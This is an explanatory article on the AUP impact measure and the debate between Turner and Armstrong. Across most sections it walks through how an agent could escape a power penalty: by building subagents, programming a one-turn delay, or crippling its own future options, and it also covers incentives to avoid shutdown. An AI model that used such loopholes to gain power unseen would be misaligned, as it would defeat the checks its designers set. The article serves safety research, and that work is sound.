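# Alex Turner's replies to the subagent problem for impact measures

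## The penalty Turner proposed and how Armstrong's subagent escapes it

An impact measure is a penalty that designers add to an AI system's objective to discourage large effects on the world or large gains in power. Designers often get the objective slightly wrong, and a capable system that pursues it may do irreversible damage. Alex Turner developed an impact measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP) as a graduate student at Oregon State University. Filan (2021), who interviewed Turner for the podcast AXRP, described his research as the analysis of AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve. AUP comes out of that approach and penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals, including goals that nobody has asked it to pursue.

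In early 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had designed impact measures himself, showed that an agent under this penalty could escape it by building a second agent, called a subagent. The penalty does not count the subagent's power as the first agent's own. Armstrong had already raised this concern in general terms in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016). Turner answered the 2020 version with a redesigned penalty, which he later withdrew. Researchers still build on the original penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates it and extends it to other ways of scoring actions, with a strength that adjusts automatically as the system runs.

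### States, rewards and values

AUP is a reinforcement learning method, where an agent chooses actions to earn numerical reward. At each turn the world is in some state, such as the position of every object on a grid. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to what happened. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward $n$ turns away by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1000 three turns away is worth $1000 \times 0.729 = 729$ now.

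A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value $V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows the best possible policy for $R$. The action value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows the best policy for $R$ from the next turn on. Turner calls these quantities attainable utilities. They measure what the agent could get if it tried, even if it never does, and Armstrong's attack exploits this difference between what the agent could do and what it actually does.

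### The penalty

The designer gives the agent a task reward $R$ and, separately, a list of auxiliary rewards $R_1, R_2, \dots$ that serve only as gauges. One of the available actions is the no-op, written $\varnothing$, which does nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

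$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Take one auxiliary reward. Work out how well the agent could do on it by taking $a$ and then devoting itself to that reward, and how well it could do by idling for one turn and then devoting itself to that reward. The gap between the two figures, whichever is larger, goes into the sum. The agent then maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where the designer picks $\lambda$ to set how cautious the agent should be. (Before multiplying, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scaling term, such as the sum of the no-op values, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards make no difference.)

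Money, computing hardware and access to other people's machines give an agent power because they help with almost any goal. Acquiring them increases many attainable utilities at once, so the sum rises sharply. Nobody has to specify which resources are dangerous or what the correct goal would have been.

The 2019 paper focuses more on damage, which lowers attainable utility. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. The paper also penalises increases, to deter agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off can achieve nothing once it is off, so avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utilities relative to doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would not penalise this.

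Turner and his coauthors tested the idea in five small gridworlds, each with a tempting side effect such as shoving a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. They used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards by default, but in the crate world five were enough to make the agent avoid that side effect.

The formula also sets a baseline, which is what the agent's action is compared with. One possible baseline is the starting state, but then the agent is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline instead compares the present with the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, which can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. If a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, the vase differs from the baseline for as long as it stays intact, so the robot collects its reward and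 then puts the vase back on the belt to be smashed. The inaction variant of AUP did this in the experiments.

Turner and colleagues therefore chose the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with a single no-op at the same step. This baseline penalizes each action once and never penalizes doing nothing. Never penalizing inaction seems harmless, even desirable, in a world with only one agent.

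### A robot that keeps its distance from the teleporters

Armstrong published his first worked example on 28 January 2020, in a post now titled *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot stands in a very long corridor and gets a reward of 1 for pressing a blue button far along it. Every three squares, the top wall has an alcove containing a teleporter. A robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. There is also a red button that no robot can reach on foot. The only auxiliary reward gives $\Omega$ for standing on the red button, so its value depends on how soon the robot could get to a teleporter.

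Armstrong leaves the quantities as symbols. Put in $\Omega = 1000$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and start the robot two moves from the nearest teleporter. It could be on the red button in three turns, two to walk and one to teleport, so the attainable utility is 729. If it takes a step closer, the red button is two turns away and the value becomes 810. Compared with staying put, that step costs

$$1000 \times (0.81 - 0.729) = 81.$$

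A step away lowers the value to 656.1 and incurs a penalty of 72.9. (These figures compare the states that result from acting and from idling. The $Q$ version above also counts the turn spent acting, which multiplies both by another 0.9 and doesn't affect the argument.) Since the blue button is worth at most 1, neither step is worth taking. Armstrong leaves out Turner's rescaling, so the large $\Omega$ makes the penalty outweigh the reward, which would otherwise require a large $\lambda$.

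So far the penalty works, keeping the robot from seeking the power available to it. The alcoves are alternately one and two squares deep, so the robot can zigzag down the corridor, always exactly two moves from some teleporter, and reach the blue button without incurring a penalty.

Now suppose the robot can assemble and program a second robot from parts lying around. It builds this subagent on the square beside it. Throughout construction, the robot is still two moves from a teleporter, and its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter and jump. Its attainable utility is 729 whether it fits the next part or idles, so the penalty for each step is $|729 - 729| = 0$.

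Once the subagent is running, the builder does nothing from then on. The penalty then compares a no-op with a no-op, so the difference is zero whatever else happens in the world. Meanwhile, the subagent walks to the teleporter, gains the power the penalty was meant to deny, and jumps to the blue button. Armstrong confirmed, when Turner asked, that the reward is earned if any robot presses the button.

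Once built, the subagent needs three turns to press the button. The builder therefore earns more reward by building it than by walking to the button whenever the walk would take over three turns longer than the construction. If the walk takes 40 turns and the construction five, the subagent presses the button on turn eight, for a discounted reward of 0.43, compared with about 0.015 for walking.

Armstrong also covers the case in which something prevents the builder from idling. The builder can then move back and forth at a constant distance from the teleporters. Alternatively, the subagent can commit itself to teleporting to the red button within two turns if the builder ever asks, and then dismantle the builder. The builder never asks, but it could, and the formula measures only what the builder could do, so by that measure the builder has lost nothing.

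### Whose power the penalty measures

The second post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which Armstrong published on 24 February 2020, explains why this happens. In its example, the auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button, and the builder stands eight turns away from it, so the attainable utility is $\gamma^8$, or 0.43 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the subagent wandered to one square from the button and then took up the auxiliary goal, it could collect the reward in one move, for a value of 0.9. The penalty still uses 0.43, because it is defined by what would happen if the *builder* switched to pursuing the auxiliary reward, and the builder is still eight turns away.

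The obvious repair is to add the subagent's attainable utility to the builder's, but Armstrong doubts that anyone can define that utility. The builder might set loose a boulder that rolls past the red button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder would achieve if it decided to turn south. Much the same is true of a subagent with hardwired programming, because its program fixes its path as firmly as momentum fixes the boulder's. A formula that counted the power of subagents would therefore first need a test for what a subagent is.

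The builder can escape the penalty only by making a subagent that it cannot redirect. If it could shout "go south" and the subagent would obey, shouting would be the builder's best policy for the auxiliary reward. Its attainable utility would rise to 0.9, and the builder would be penalized for the change.

How freely the subagent can act depends on the baseline. The stepwise baseline restricts it least, because once the builder has settled into permanent no-ops, it incurs no penalty for anything the subagent does. The builder therefore only has to avoid a penalty for building the subagent. To do this, Armstrong has the builder program the subagent to do nothing for two turns, so that it cannot affect the builder's route to the red button, and to act freely afterwards.

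Turner and colleagues already used a partial remedy. They knew that a one-turn comparison misses delayed effects, so their planning agents simulated a series of further no-ops after each action before measuring the attainable utilities. Armstrong grants that this helps. The builder idles both in the simulation and in reality, so the subagent cannot behave well in the simulated future and badly in the actual one. In his analysis, the penalty then works like one with an inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists.

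### Gains escape, losses do not

Under the inaction baseline the result splits in two, and Armstrong takes increases and decreases in attainable utility separately.

Suppose first that the penalty applies only when the builder's attainable utility rises above its starting level of $\gamma^8$. The builder must then stay at least eight squares from the red button, so it has to reach the blue button through a winding corridor, which takes 28 turns. A subagent can go straight there in nine turns. Building one is therefore the better plan if this takes fewer than 19 turns and triggers no penalty itself.

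The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat. If the subagent's route ran over the red button, the builder could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so the builder's attainable utility would climb towards 1 as the subagent approached, and the builder would be penalized. But the subagent only has to avoid bringing about the auxiliary outcome, which is a much weaker restriction than the original one, under which the builder may not even become *able* to bring it about.

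Suppose that the penalty applies only to losses. Armstrong puts the red button 15 turns away, which makes its attainable utility $\gamma^{15}$, about 0.21. He also supposes that the subagent has no legs unless the builder gives up its own, in which case the builder cannot walk to the button. If the subagent then pursues other goals, the builder's attainable utility drops to zero and it incurs the full penalty of 0.21. If the subagent presses the red button in time, this only postpones the penalties, because the button gives its reward once. Nothing remains to be attained afterwards, and penalties accumulate from then on. The builder can avoid the penalty by making a subagent that obeys orders, since it can then still have the button pressed on demand. In that case the builder has not lost power in the relevant sense, and the penalty has worked as intended.

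Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger, but not weaker, than this kind of penalty would allow. That is the opposite of what a measure meant to limit power should permit. He thinks the result is far worse for AUP than for relative reachability, an earlier measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent only for losing the ability to reach states of the world.

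AUP itself penalises absolute change, so a subagent has to satisfy both conditions. In one of Armstrong's examples, the builder started eight turns from the red button and has given the subagent the only pair of legs. The subagent must stay close enough to reach the button within eight turns of an order, but must take all eight to get there. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash while carrying a bank card, and thinks it "very doable".

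This result is less certain beyond toy worlds. Armstrong has a general mathematical argument for the asymmetry between gains and losses, but his claim that a real system could build a suitable subagent is a judgement about ingenuity. His gridworlds have one auxiliary reward each, and he concedes that a large set would impose a great many constraints. But he points out that the subagent is itself intelligent and can satisfy constraints that a simple machine could not. The subagent also doesn't have to reduce the penalty to zero. Almost anything useful the agent does will incur some penalty, so the subagent only has to be the option with the smaller penalty. In his summary of the inaction case, he says that a subagent under AUP is "probably" possible to build and that, once built, it "mostly" neutralises the penalty.

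## Turner's first reply and the redesigned penalty, early 2020

Turner replied in the comments under Armstrong's *Appendix*. He was glad to see the argument written up and accepted its main point, that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power. He called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement" and promised partial solutions in the second half of *Reframing Impact*, the series of posts he was then writing.

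The subagent problem reminded Turner of the easy problem of wireheading. An agent wireheads when it tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Designers can remove the incentive to tamper by having the agent judge future outcomes by its current goal, rather than endlessly blocking one trick after another. Turner hoped for a similar fix to the subagent problem. Defining an agent's ability to achieve a fully specified goal involves no difficult question about human values, so he thought a clean definition ought to exist.

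Turner had two smaller reservations. He doubted Armstrong's view that a set of auxiliary rewards rich enough to defeat the subagent would probably also keep the agent from acting. He also noted that the example implicitly expands what the agent can do by letting it send requests to the subagent and program the subagent to react to past events. He considered this legitimate but wanted it stated, and Armstrong agreed.

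To accept the argument, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, had to give up his 2018 claim that creating a high-impact successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent". Commenters doubted this claim at the time. One imagined a powerful machine that pursues its builder's real goal but would switch to an auxiliary goal if the builder "asked nicely", which is very close to Armstrong's subagent. The 2018 design included a safeguard called intent verification, a mathematical test meant to stop the agent from gaming the measurement, but the equations Turner published in 2020 have no such test.

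### Power as the source of catastrophe

Turner's redesign rests on a conjecture about why a capable system with the wrong goal would do great harm. He calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. His catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC) reads: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He derives it from the claims that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future, and that an AI system would realistically take that control away only to gain power for its own goal.

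Turner allows exceptions to the conjecture. For some wrong goals, the best policy is to do nothing, which harms nobody. A system that valued human suffering would hurt people as an end in itself, and one that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war without seeking power. His case for the conjecture is informal and covers only a single capable system acting on the world, not the wider effects of many developers deploying such systems.

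If the conjecture is right, designers can prevent most catastrophes by making the agent unwilling to gain power, even if they don't know what people value. Turner calls this idea AUP-conceptual. The agent earns reward for its task, minus a scaled penalty for how much its actions change its power. In his example, such an agent making paperclips would make its production a little more efficient, but would not build lots of factories or copy itself.

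Turner distinguished AUP-conceptual from any equation meant to implement it. An impact measure can fail because its concept doesn't capture what people want, or because its equation doesn't implement the concept. Armstrong's subagent looks like a failure of the equation, since AUP-conceptual would discourage an agent from copying itself, but the 2019 formula lets it build a second agent without a penalty.

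### From survival to the agent's own task

On 27 February 2020, three days after Armstrong's illustrated post, Turner published *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman*. In it, he assumes the agent can compute optimal policies instantly, and he changes the penalty one piece at a time.

Turner started with the original AUP penalty and a single auxiliary reward for survival, which is 1 when the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. This reward is a good measure of power, because resources, control over people and freedom from shutdown all help an agent survive. Turner thought the penalty would seem to catch all the classic disaster scenarios if the comparison ran over a week instead of a single turn.

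He then described how a superintelligent agent might get round it. The agent builds a machine that watches for signs that the agent is trying to maximise survival. If the machine detects any, it holds the agent to its original survival prospects. The agent's attainable utility for survival therefore never changes, however much power it gains for its real task. The machine works like Armstrong's subagent, which also responds to a change of goal that never happens.

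While *Reframing Impact* was still coming out, a commenter had traced this weakness to the auxiliary reward itself. To measure it, one has to ask how well the agent would do if someone surgically replaced its goal, and the agent can arrange the world so that the surgery achieves nothing. Turner's remedy was to use the task reward $R$ as the auxiliary reward. This is own-reward AUP, and his equation 2 gives its first form:

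$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}\left|Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The reasoning comes from the CCC. An agent with goal $R$ seeks power because power makes it better able to achieve $R$, so the penalty should fall on becoming better able to achieve $R$. Defining the penalty with $R$ itself also avoids relying on survival, which can diverge from $R$ in strange situations. Turner had already raised this idea as TurnTrout in a review of his 2018 post, where he asked what happens if an agent maximises a utility function while penalising itself for becoming more able to maximise it.

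### Immediate reward, scale and losses

Equation 2 has a side effect, because an action value includes the current turn's reward:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma F(s,a).$$

Here $F(s,a)$ stands for the agent's future prospects: the average of $V^*_R$ over the states that may follow action $a$, weighted by their probabilities. If a turn's work earns 1 and leaves the agent's prospects exactly as they were, equation 2 still puts a penalty on that 1. Turner wanted the agent to be free to earn reward as long as it gained no power, so he removed the current turn's reward from the comparison. Write $\Delta$ for what remains, the difference in future prospects between acting and idling:

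$$\Delta(s,a) = F(s,a) - F(s,\varnothing).$$

Equation 3 then makes the penalty $\lambda\,|\Delta(s,a)|\,/\,Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$. Turner credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with pointing out that this change is safe only if it is safe for an agent to grab as much $R$ as it can in a single step, since the penalty no longer covers such gains.

The next change concerns the divisor. $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$ grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty for a given gain shrinks. Turner thought that it should if anything grow. He guessed that an agent could raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. He also thought that a superintelligence has nearly the same attainable utility inside a sealed box as outside it, so even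 dangerous changes might look small in absolute terms. Equation 4 therefore divides by what the agent loses by idling for one turn:

$$\lambda\,\frac{|\Delta(s,a)|}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

(If idling is already optimal, the divisor is zero and the agent simply idles.)

Suppose the agent takes the next step of the best possible plan for $R$, and neither this step nor idling earns any immediate reward. Then $V^*_R(s)$ is $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, and $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$ is $\gamma$ times the expected value after idling. The divisor is therefore $\gamma\Delta$, and the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$ regardless of $\Delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is $1.01\lambda$. If the agent is walking down an empty corridor towards a single reward, equation 3 gives a penalty of only about $0.01\lambda$ for the same step.

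Turner wanted this effect because an agent might try to prevent its own shutdown. If the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes, it loses almost nothing by idling for one turn, since it can still prevent the shutdown on the next turn. $\Delta$ is then close to zero, as was the old penalty. The new divisor is also close to zero, so the agent receives a substantial penalty for following its best plan.

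Turner later said that the divisor was the one improvement that didn't follow directly from AUP-conceptual. He had found it by looking for a rescaling that would make sense in many situations and that an agent couldn't exploit. A commenter suggested that an agent could exploit it, because the divisor is large when the best available action is extremely good, and moderate gains in power are then only lightly penalized. Suppose an action raises the agent's prospects by 0.08. If idling would lose the agent 0.08, the penalty is $\lambda$, but if the agent has an option so good that idling would lose it 0.8, the penalty falls to $0.1\lambda$. The agent might therefore arrange its opportunities so that it can gain power with little penalty at chosen moments. Turner answered that bounded rewards might prevent this problem, and agreed that the equation needed checking for strange incentives, partly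 by experiment.

The last change drops the penalty for losses, which the original AUP used to deter damage. With $R$ as the only gauge, Turner saw no reason to keep it. A cautious agent often has to pass up the best plan for $R$, which lowers its attainable utility, and it shouldn't pay for that. Nor should it pay for using up a reward that can be collected only once. The result is equation 5:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\left(F(s,a) - F(s,\varnothing),\; 0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

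The agent gets its task reward, minus $\lambda$ times any increase in its future prospects over idling, measured against the cost of idling.

Armstrong had just argued that subagents defeat a penalty on gains in power but leave a penalty on losses largely intact, and Equation 5 keeps only the penalty on gains. His analysis used a separate auxiliary reward, so it doesn't automatically apply to Equation 5, but the redesigned penalty now depends entirely on $R$ measuring power in a way that a subagent cannot distort.

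Turner regarded the no-op as the only arbitrary choice left in the equation, and thought a randomly selected action would work equally well as long as it didn't systematically help the agent gain attainable utility. To set $\lambda$, designers would start with a large value and lower it slowly until the agent did something reasonably useful. According to his earlier theorems, this procedure avoids catastrophe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is sufficiently larger (for example, ten times larger) than the penalty for the most impactful plan the designers would accept. The theorems don't settle whether equation 5 meets that condition in a realistic world.

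### The off-switch test

Turner checked equation 5 on one of the gridworlds from the 2019 paper. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two turns unless the agent disables an off-switch. The gridworld has only about 19 states.

The version of the older penalty that looks one turn ahead performs badly here. After idling for a turn, the agent could still disable the switch, so disabling it now seems to gain almost nothing. The only substantial penalty comes at the end, when reaching the goal finishes the level and wipes out every auxiliary attainable utility. That penalty is about $\lambda$ against a reward of 1, so the agent disables the switch whenever $\lambda \leq 1$. Under equation 5, it does so only when $\lambda \leq 0.125$. Equation 5 doesn't penalize the agent for finishing the level, but it does penalize it for following the best plan on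 the way there. A penalty of roughly $\lambda$ on each of eight moves would give a threshold of about one eighth.

This is an improvement because a much weaker penalty is now enough to stop the agent from disabling the off-switch. But the agent would incur the same penalty per move on a harmless errand of the same length, so the result doesn't show whether it is avoiding escape from shutdown or just avoiding long plans. The older penalty also stops the agent from disabling the switch when calculated several turns ahead, as in the full version used in the 2019 experiments. The level has nothing the agent could use to build a subagent, so the test has no bearing on Armstrong's objection. Turner called the test a sanity check and left open whether equation 5 encourages mild behaviour in more complex environments.

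Larger experiments that year didn't resolve this, because they used a different penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled AUP to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Its auxiliary reward was a single randomly generated function, separate from the task. A later paper, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses an extension of AUP only for low-impact behaviour and protects access to the off-switch with a separate term in the agent's objective.

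### Why Turner thought the subagent would no longer pay

Armstrong's subagent could head for the blue button without changing the builder's chances of reaching the red one, which gave the auxiliary reward. With own-reward AUP there is only the blue button. The builder earns the reward whichever robot presses it, so a subagent about to press it raises the reward the builder can obtain, even if the builder just waits.

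Turner concluded that equation 2 should rule out Armstrong's trick. To neutralise the penalty, the subagent would have to keep acting and idling about equally good for the builder's pursuit of $R$. That would destroy the builder's ability to do better at $R$, and Turner asked why the builder would create such a subagent.

He anticipated one objection. The agent maximises $R_{\text{AUP}}$, the reward after the penalty, while the penalty tracks its ability to obtain $R$. Could the agent become far better at obtaining $R_{\text{AUP}}$ while keeping the measured quantity still? Turner's answer was an inequality that holds in every state:

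$$V^*_R(s) \geq V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s).$$

The proof uses the fact that the penalty is never negative, so any course of action, including the best one, earns at most as much $R_{\text{AUP}}$ as $R$. If designers can keep $V^*_R$ low, the agent's ability to achieve its actual objective must stay low too.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that $V^*_R$ stays low. Only the penalty can keep it low, and the penalty compares acting with idling for a single turn. Suppose a machine that is already running will raise $V^*_R$ from 0.5 to 0.6 on the next turn, whatever the agent does. The difference between acting and idling is zero, so the agent isn't penalized for the rise. The counterexample in the appendix to Turner's own post starts from this gap in the penalty.

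There may also be a lot of room below the upper bound. If $V^*_R$ is 0.9 and expected penalties hold $V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ down to 0.2, the agent can gain 0.7 with no change in $V^*_R$. Turner noted this in a footnote and said it didn't strike him as a big deal. But a subagent that removed future penalties would produce this kind of gain, so the builder has a reason to make one. Armstrong objected in the comments that the subagent only has to cripple the builder until all the builder's actions are equivalent, and can then pursue $R$ without restriction.

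## The loophole that survived, and what Turner conceded in the same post

Turner ended the post with an appendix of remaining problems. Most of it concerns a counterexample that Armstrong sent him privately, which Turner printed with permission. Turner credits the original observation to Ofer, another participant in the online discussion of impact measures.

In the body of the post, Turner had asked why an agent would build a subagent that destroys its own ability to do better at $R$. He assumed the subagent would have to make acting and idling equally good forever. In Armstrong's counterexample, it only has to do so until it is finished, after which the builder idles without penalty, as in Armstrong's earlier examples.

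### A delay of one turn

Suppose the subagent takes $N$ turns to build, and building it is close to the best plan for $R$. The builder programs the subagent to act differently depending on when it is completed. If the builder finishes it on turn $N$, the subagent holds the builder back for one turn and then maximises $R$. If the builder finishes it on turn $N+1$, the subagent maximises $R$ at once. Either way, the subagent starts maximising $R$ at the same time, so a turn spent building is worth exactly as much as a turn spent idling.

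Armstrong gives no numbers, so this example assumes $\gamma = 0.9$, $N = 5$ and a payoff of 100 that arrives as soon as the subagent starts work.

| What the builder does this turn | Subagent finished | Payoff arrives | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds, with the delay programmed in | turn 5 | turn 6 | 53.1 |
| Pauses, then builds | turn 6 | turn 6 | 53.1 |
| Builds a subagent with no delay | turn 5 | turn 5 | 59.0 |

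Equation 5 penalizes an action only if it leaves the builder with better prospects than idling would. It measures those prospects one turn later, which divides every figure by 0.9, so equal values stay equal. With no delay, building is worth 59.0 against 53.1 for pausing, and the builder incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, or $1.11\lambda$. With the delay, building and pausing are worth the same, so there is no penalty. The penalty is also zero on each later turn of construction, even though the builder's attainable utility climbs towards 100 as the payoff gets nearer.

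The subagent has to restrain the builder during the lost turn. Otherwise, the builder could use that turn to pursue $R$ itself, and building would again look better than pausing.

The builder gives up a tenth of the payoff for this, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it would give up only a hundredth. Without the delay it would incur five penalties of $1.11\lambda$, which total about $4.55\lambda$ after discounting. The delay reduces the payoff by 5.9, so it is the better choice whenever $\lambda$ is above about 1.3. That answers Turner's question about why the builder would want such a subagent.

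### Two conditions the argument needs

Armstrong's note is only a few sentences long, and Turner's appendix doesn't test it against the details of equation 5. The independent check below suggests that the loophole is real but narrower than it looks.

The first condition is that the delay counts only once the builder can no longer remove it from the program. If the builder can delete the delay halfway through construction, its best plan for $R$ is to delete it, so building is worth 59.0 again and the penalty returns.

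Fixing the program on the first turn incurs no penalty, because the builder can expect 53.1 whether it does this or idles. If it idles, it can start an undelayed subagent on the next turn, which would also produce the reward on turn 6. But every turn of work before the program is fixed incurs the full $1.11\lambda$, because an undelayed subagent is still possible. A builder that needs three turns of preparation before it can fix the program will incur three penalties and then no more. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong similarly advises programming his earlier subagents as early as possible and hardwiring the result.

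The second condition concerns the divisor in equation 5, which is the loss from idling for one turn. Once the program is fixed, that loss is zero if building on schedule is the best plan available, and Turner's rule for a zero divisor then makes the builder idle.

This rule spoils the simplest version of the trick. Once the builder idles for a turn, the subagent will be finished late and will start work immediately. Assume it would also start immediately if it were finished even later. Then there is no slack left, the builder would lose 5.9 by pausing again, and each remaining turn of construction incurs $1.11\lambda$. Programming in a longer delay only adds more idle turns at the start. Making building only very slightly better than pausing doesn't help either, because the divisor shrinks along with the gain and the penalty is still $1.11\lambda$.

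The trick does work if the builder has some other option that is a little better for $R$ than building. Suppose that on some turn it could start a different plan worth 54. The divisor is then $54 - 53.1 = 0.9$, the gain from building is still zero, and so is the penalty. The builder turns down the plan worth 54, which would be penalized, and keeps building. Armstrong assumed only that building is *close* to optimal, so such an option can exist. The builder would need one on every turn after the first, which seems a modest requirement for a capable agent in a complicated world, though nobody has shown that it would always be met.

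Turner added his rule only to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives some protection against the loophole. Equation 3 has a different divisor and no such rule, and there the loophole works just as Armstrong describes.

Where the loophole works, it also undermines Turner's strategy of starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it slowly. A plan with no penalty is attractive at any $\lambda$, so the agent would build the subagent while $\lambda$ was still too high for the agent to do a harmless task.

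### Restricting one's own future actions

The delay works only because the builder has restricted its own future actions. Armstrong generalized this point in a later message, which Turner added to the appendix. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change its attainable utility, and building a subagent is only a particularly clear way to do so.

Two examples in Armstrong's illustrated post need no second agent. One is the rolling boulder, which can do a job for the builder without changing what the builder itself could achieve.

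In the other example, the robot restricts its own movement. It would normally be penalized for taking the direct corridor to the blue button, because the corridor passes too close to the red one. But if the robot can first disable its ability to turn while walking, it can go straight down the corridor without a penalty, because it could not turn aside to the red button at any point. The penalty here applies only to gains. If it also applied to losses, the robot would be penalized for losing access to the red button when it disabled its turning.

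Equation 5 tracks the blue button itself, so disabling its steering wouldn't help a robot. The robot would still be walking towards the reward that the penalty measures. To escape equation 5, an agent has to give up some of its ability to pursue $R$, and the one-turn delay gives up only a little.

Armstrong also describes what he calls the ultimate subagent, a machine that keeps the original agent in a box and is committed to obeying its orders in circumstances that will never arise. He points out that this machine is really the original agent with fewer restrictions, so there is little difference between saying that the agent has built a successor and saying that it has modified itself.

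One commenter asked how an agent would come to have these abilities, given that designers start with a high penalty on acquiring power. Armstrong replied that the agent has enormous *potential* power from the start, meaning all the power it could accumulate by following its best strategy. The penalty is supposed to stop the agent from turning potential power into actual power, but in his examples the agent does this without being penalized.

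Turner replied that he basically agreed with the general diagnosis, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself. His *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) already lists a related open problem, the agent's incentive to modify itself so that it follows a milder decision rule.

### What Turner granted

Turner wrote that he didn't think "we can pack up and go home" after equation 5. In the comments, he said more bluntly that nobody should put the equation in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, because he did not consider it safe. He thought there was a chance it would work, but he didn't think that was good enough.

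He also granted that equation 5 gives an agent a reason to commit itself to permanent inaction as soon as it can. Idling is never penalized, so the agent does best if the reward arrives while it idles. A footnote adds a related incentive to build a subagent. Even a plan that gains no power overall will make the agent's attainable utility fluctuate, and equation 5 penalizes each rise without crediting each fall, so the agent might build a subagent just to smooth out the fluctuations. Turner doubted that the subagent would need to be all-powerful, since there should be plenty of easier ways to smooth them out, but he said the two incentives together were probably one of the main remaining problems with the equation.

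Turner did not think any of this doomed AUP. He thought the redesign had closed a wide class of loopholes by removing the separate auxiliary reward, leaving the exact way the equation measures inaction as the next weak point. That might be one more design choice to improve. The underlying task of keeping $V^*_R$ low still looked simple to him.

### Whether past fixes predict future ones

Turner was optimistic partly because of AUP's history. He wrote that people had repeatedly said some problem doomed AUP, that he had answered that it was probably a matter of design, and that the problem had then turned out to be solvable. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its record so far. After $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the rule puts the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Turner gives no count, but if five problems out of five had been solved,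 the chance for the sixth would be $6/7$, or about 86%. He would therefore be surprised if this problem were insurmountable. In a footnote he conceded that the problem had survived all his other improvements, which is evidence that it is harder than the earlier ones, though he didn't think the evidence was strong.

Armstrong playfully turned the argument around. People had kept saying that some impact measure would work, and he had kept saying that he could break it and then finding a way. By Laplace's rule, he would be surprised if this measure were the one that finally worked.

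More seriously, Turner said that impact measures all seemed to him to fail for the same reason, though he couldn't say what it was. This feeling came from years of building and breaking such measures, and it had led him to expect that subagents would be a problem for AUP long before he could show it formally. In AUP's favour, he said that this counterexample had been harder to find than usual. He was also surprised that half of AUP, the penalty on *losing* power, had held up, since he wouldn't have expected such a restriction to be unhackable. He had just removed that penalty from equation 5. He hoped that AUP could be made to work for superintelligences but expected that it couldn't.

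Turner and Armstrong drew on much the same history, but Turner counted the problems people had solved, while Armstrong counted the measures people had broken. Each fix adds one to both counts, because a problem needs fixing only when a measure has failed. Their conclusions are also compatible. Suppose that each new problem has a 90% chance of being solved and that ten more are waiting. Turner would be right to bet on solving the next one, but the chance of solving all ten would be only about 35%. A superintelligent agent needs just one loophole, so Armstrong's count is more relevant to deciding whether to rely on a measure. It is less relevant to whether further research is worthwhile, which was the question Turner thought he was answering.

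Turner's record is also weaker than it looks. In 2018 he had already cited the ease of past fixes as a reason for hope, and *Towards a New Impact Measure* marks the problem of high-impact successors with a tick, which could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". Armstrong's examples later reopened that problem. In the 2018 post, Turner even asked whether the fixes were correcting a finite number of departures from a sound idea, or whether AUP needed a different formulation.

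A commenter under the 2020 post raised the same doubt, saying that the record might equally be a reason to expect an endless series of patches. Turner answered that one could say this of any approach to AI alignment. He expected the patches to end because he thought the idea behind AUP, pursuing a goal without gaining power, was correct and simple enough to have a clean implementation. He would be surprised if it had none, but he thought there was "a significant chance Stuart is right". His argument from simplicity is better than the one from Laplace's rule because it gives a reason to expect the problems to run out, but it depends on the idea being as simple as it sounds.

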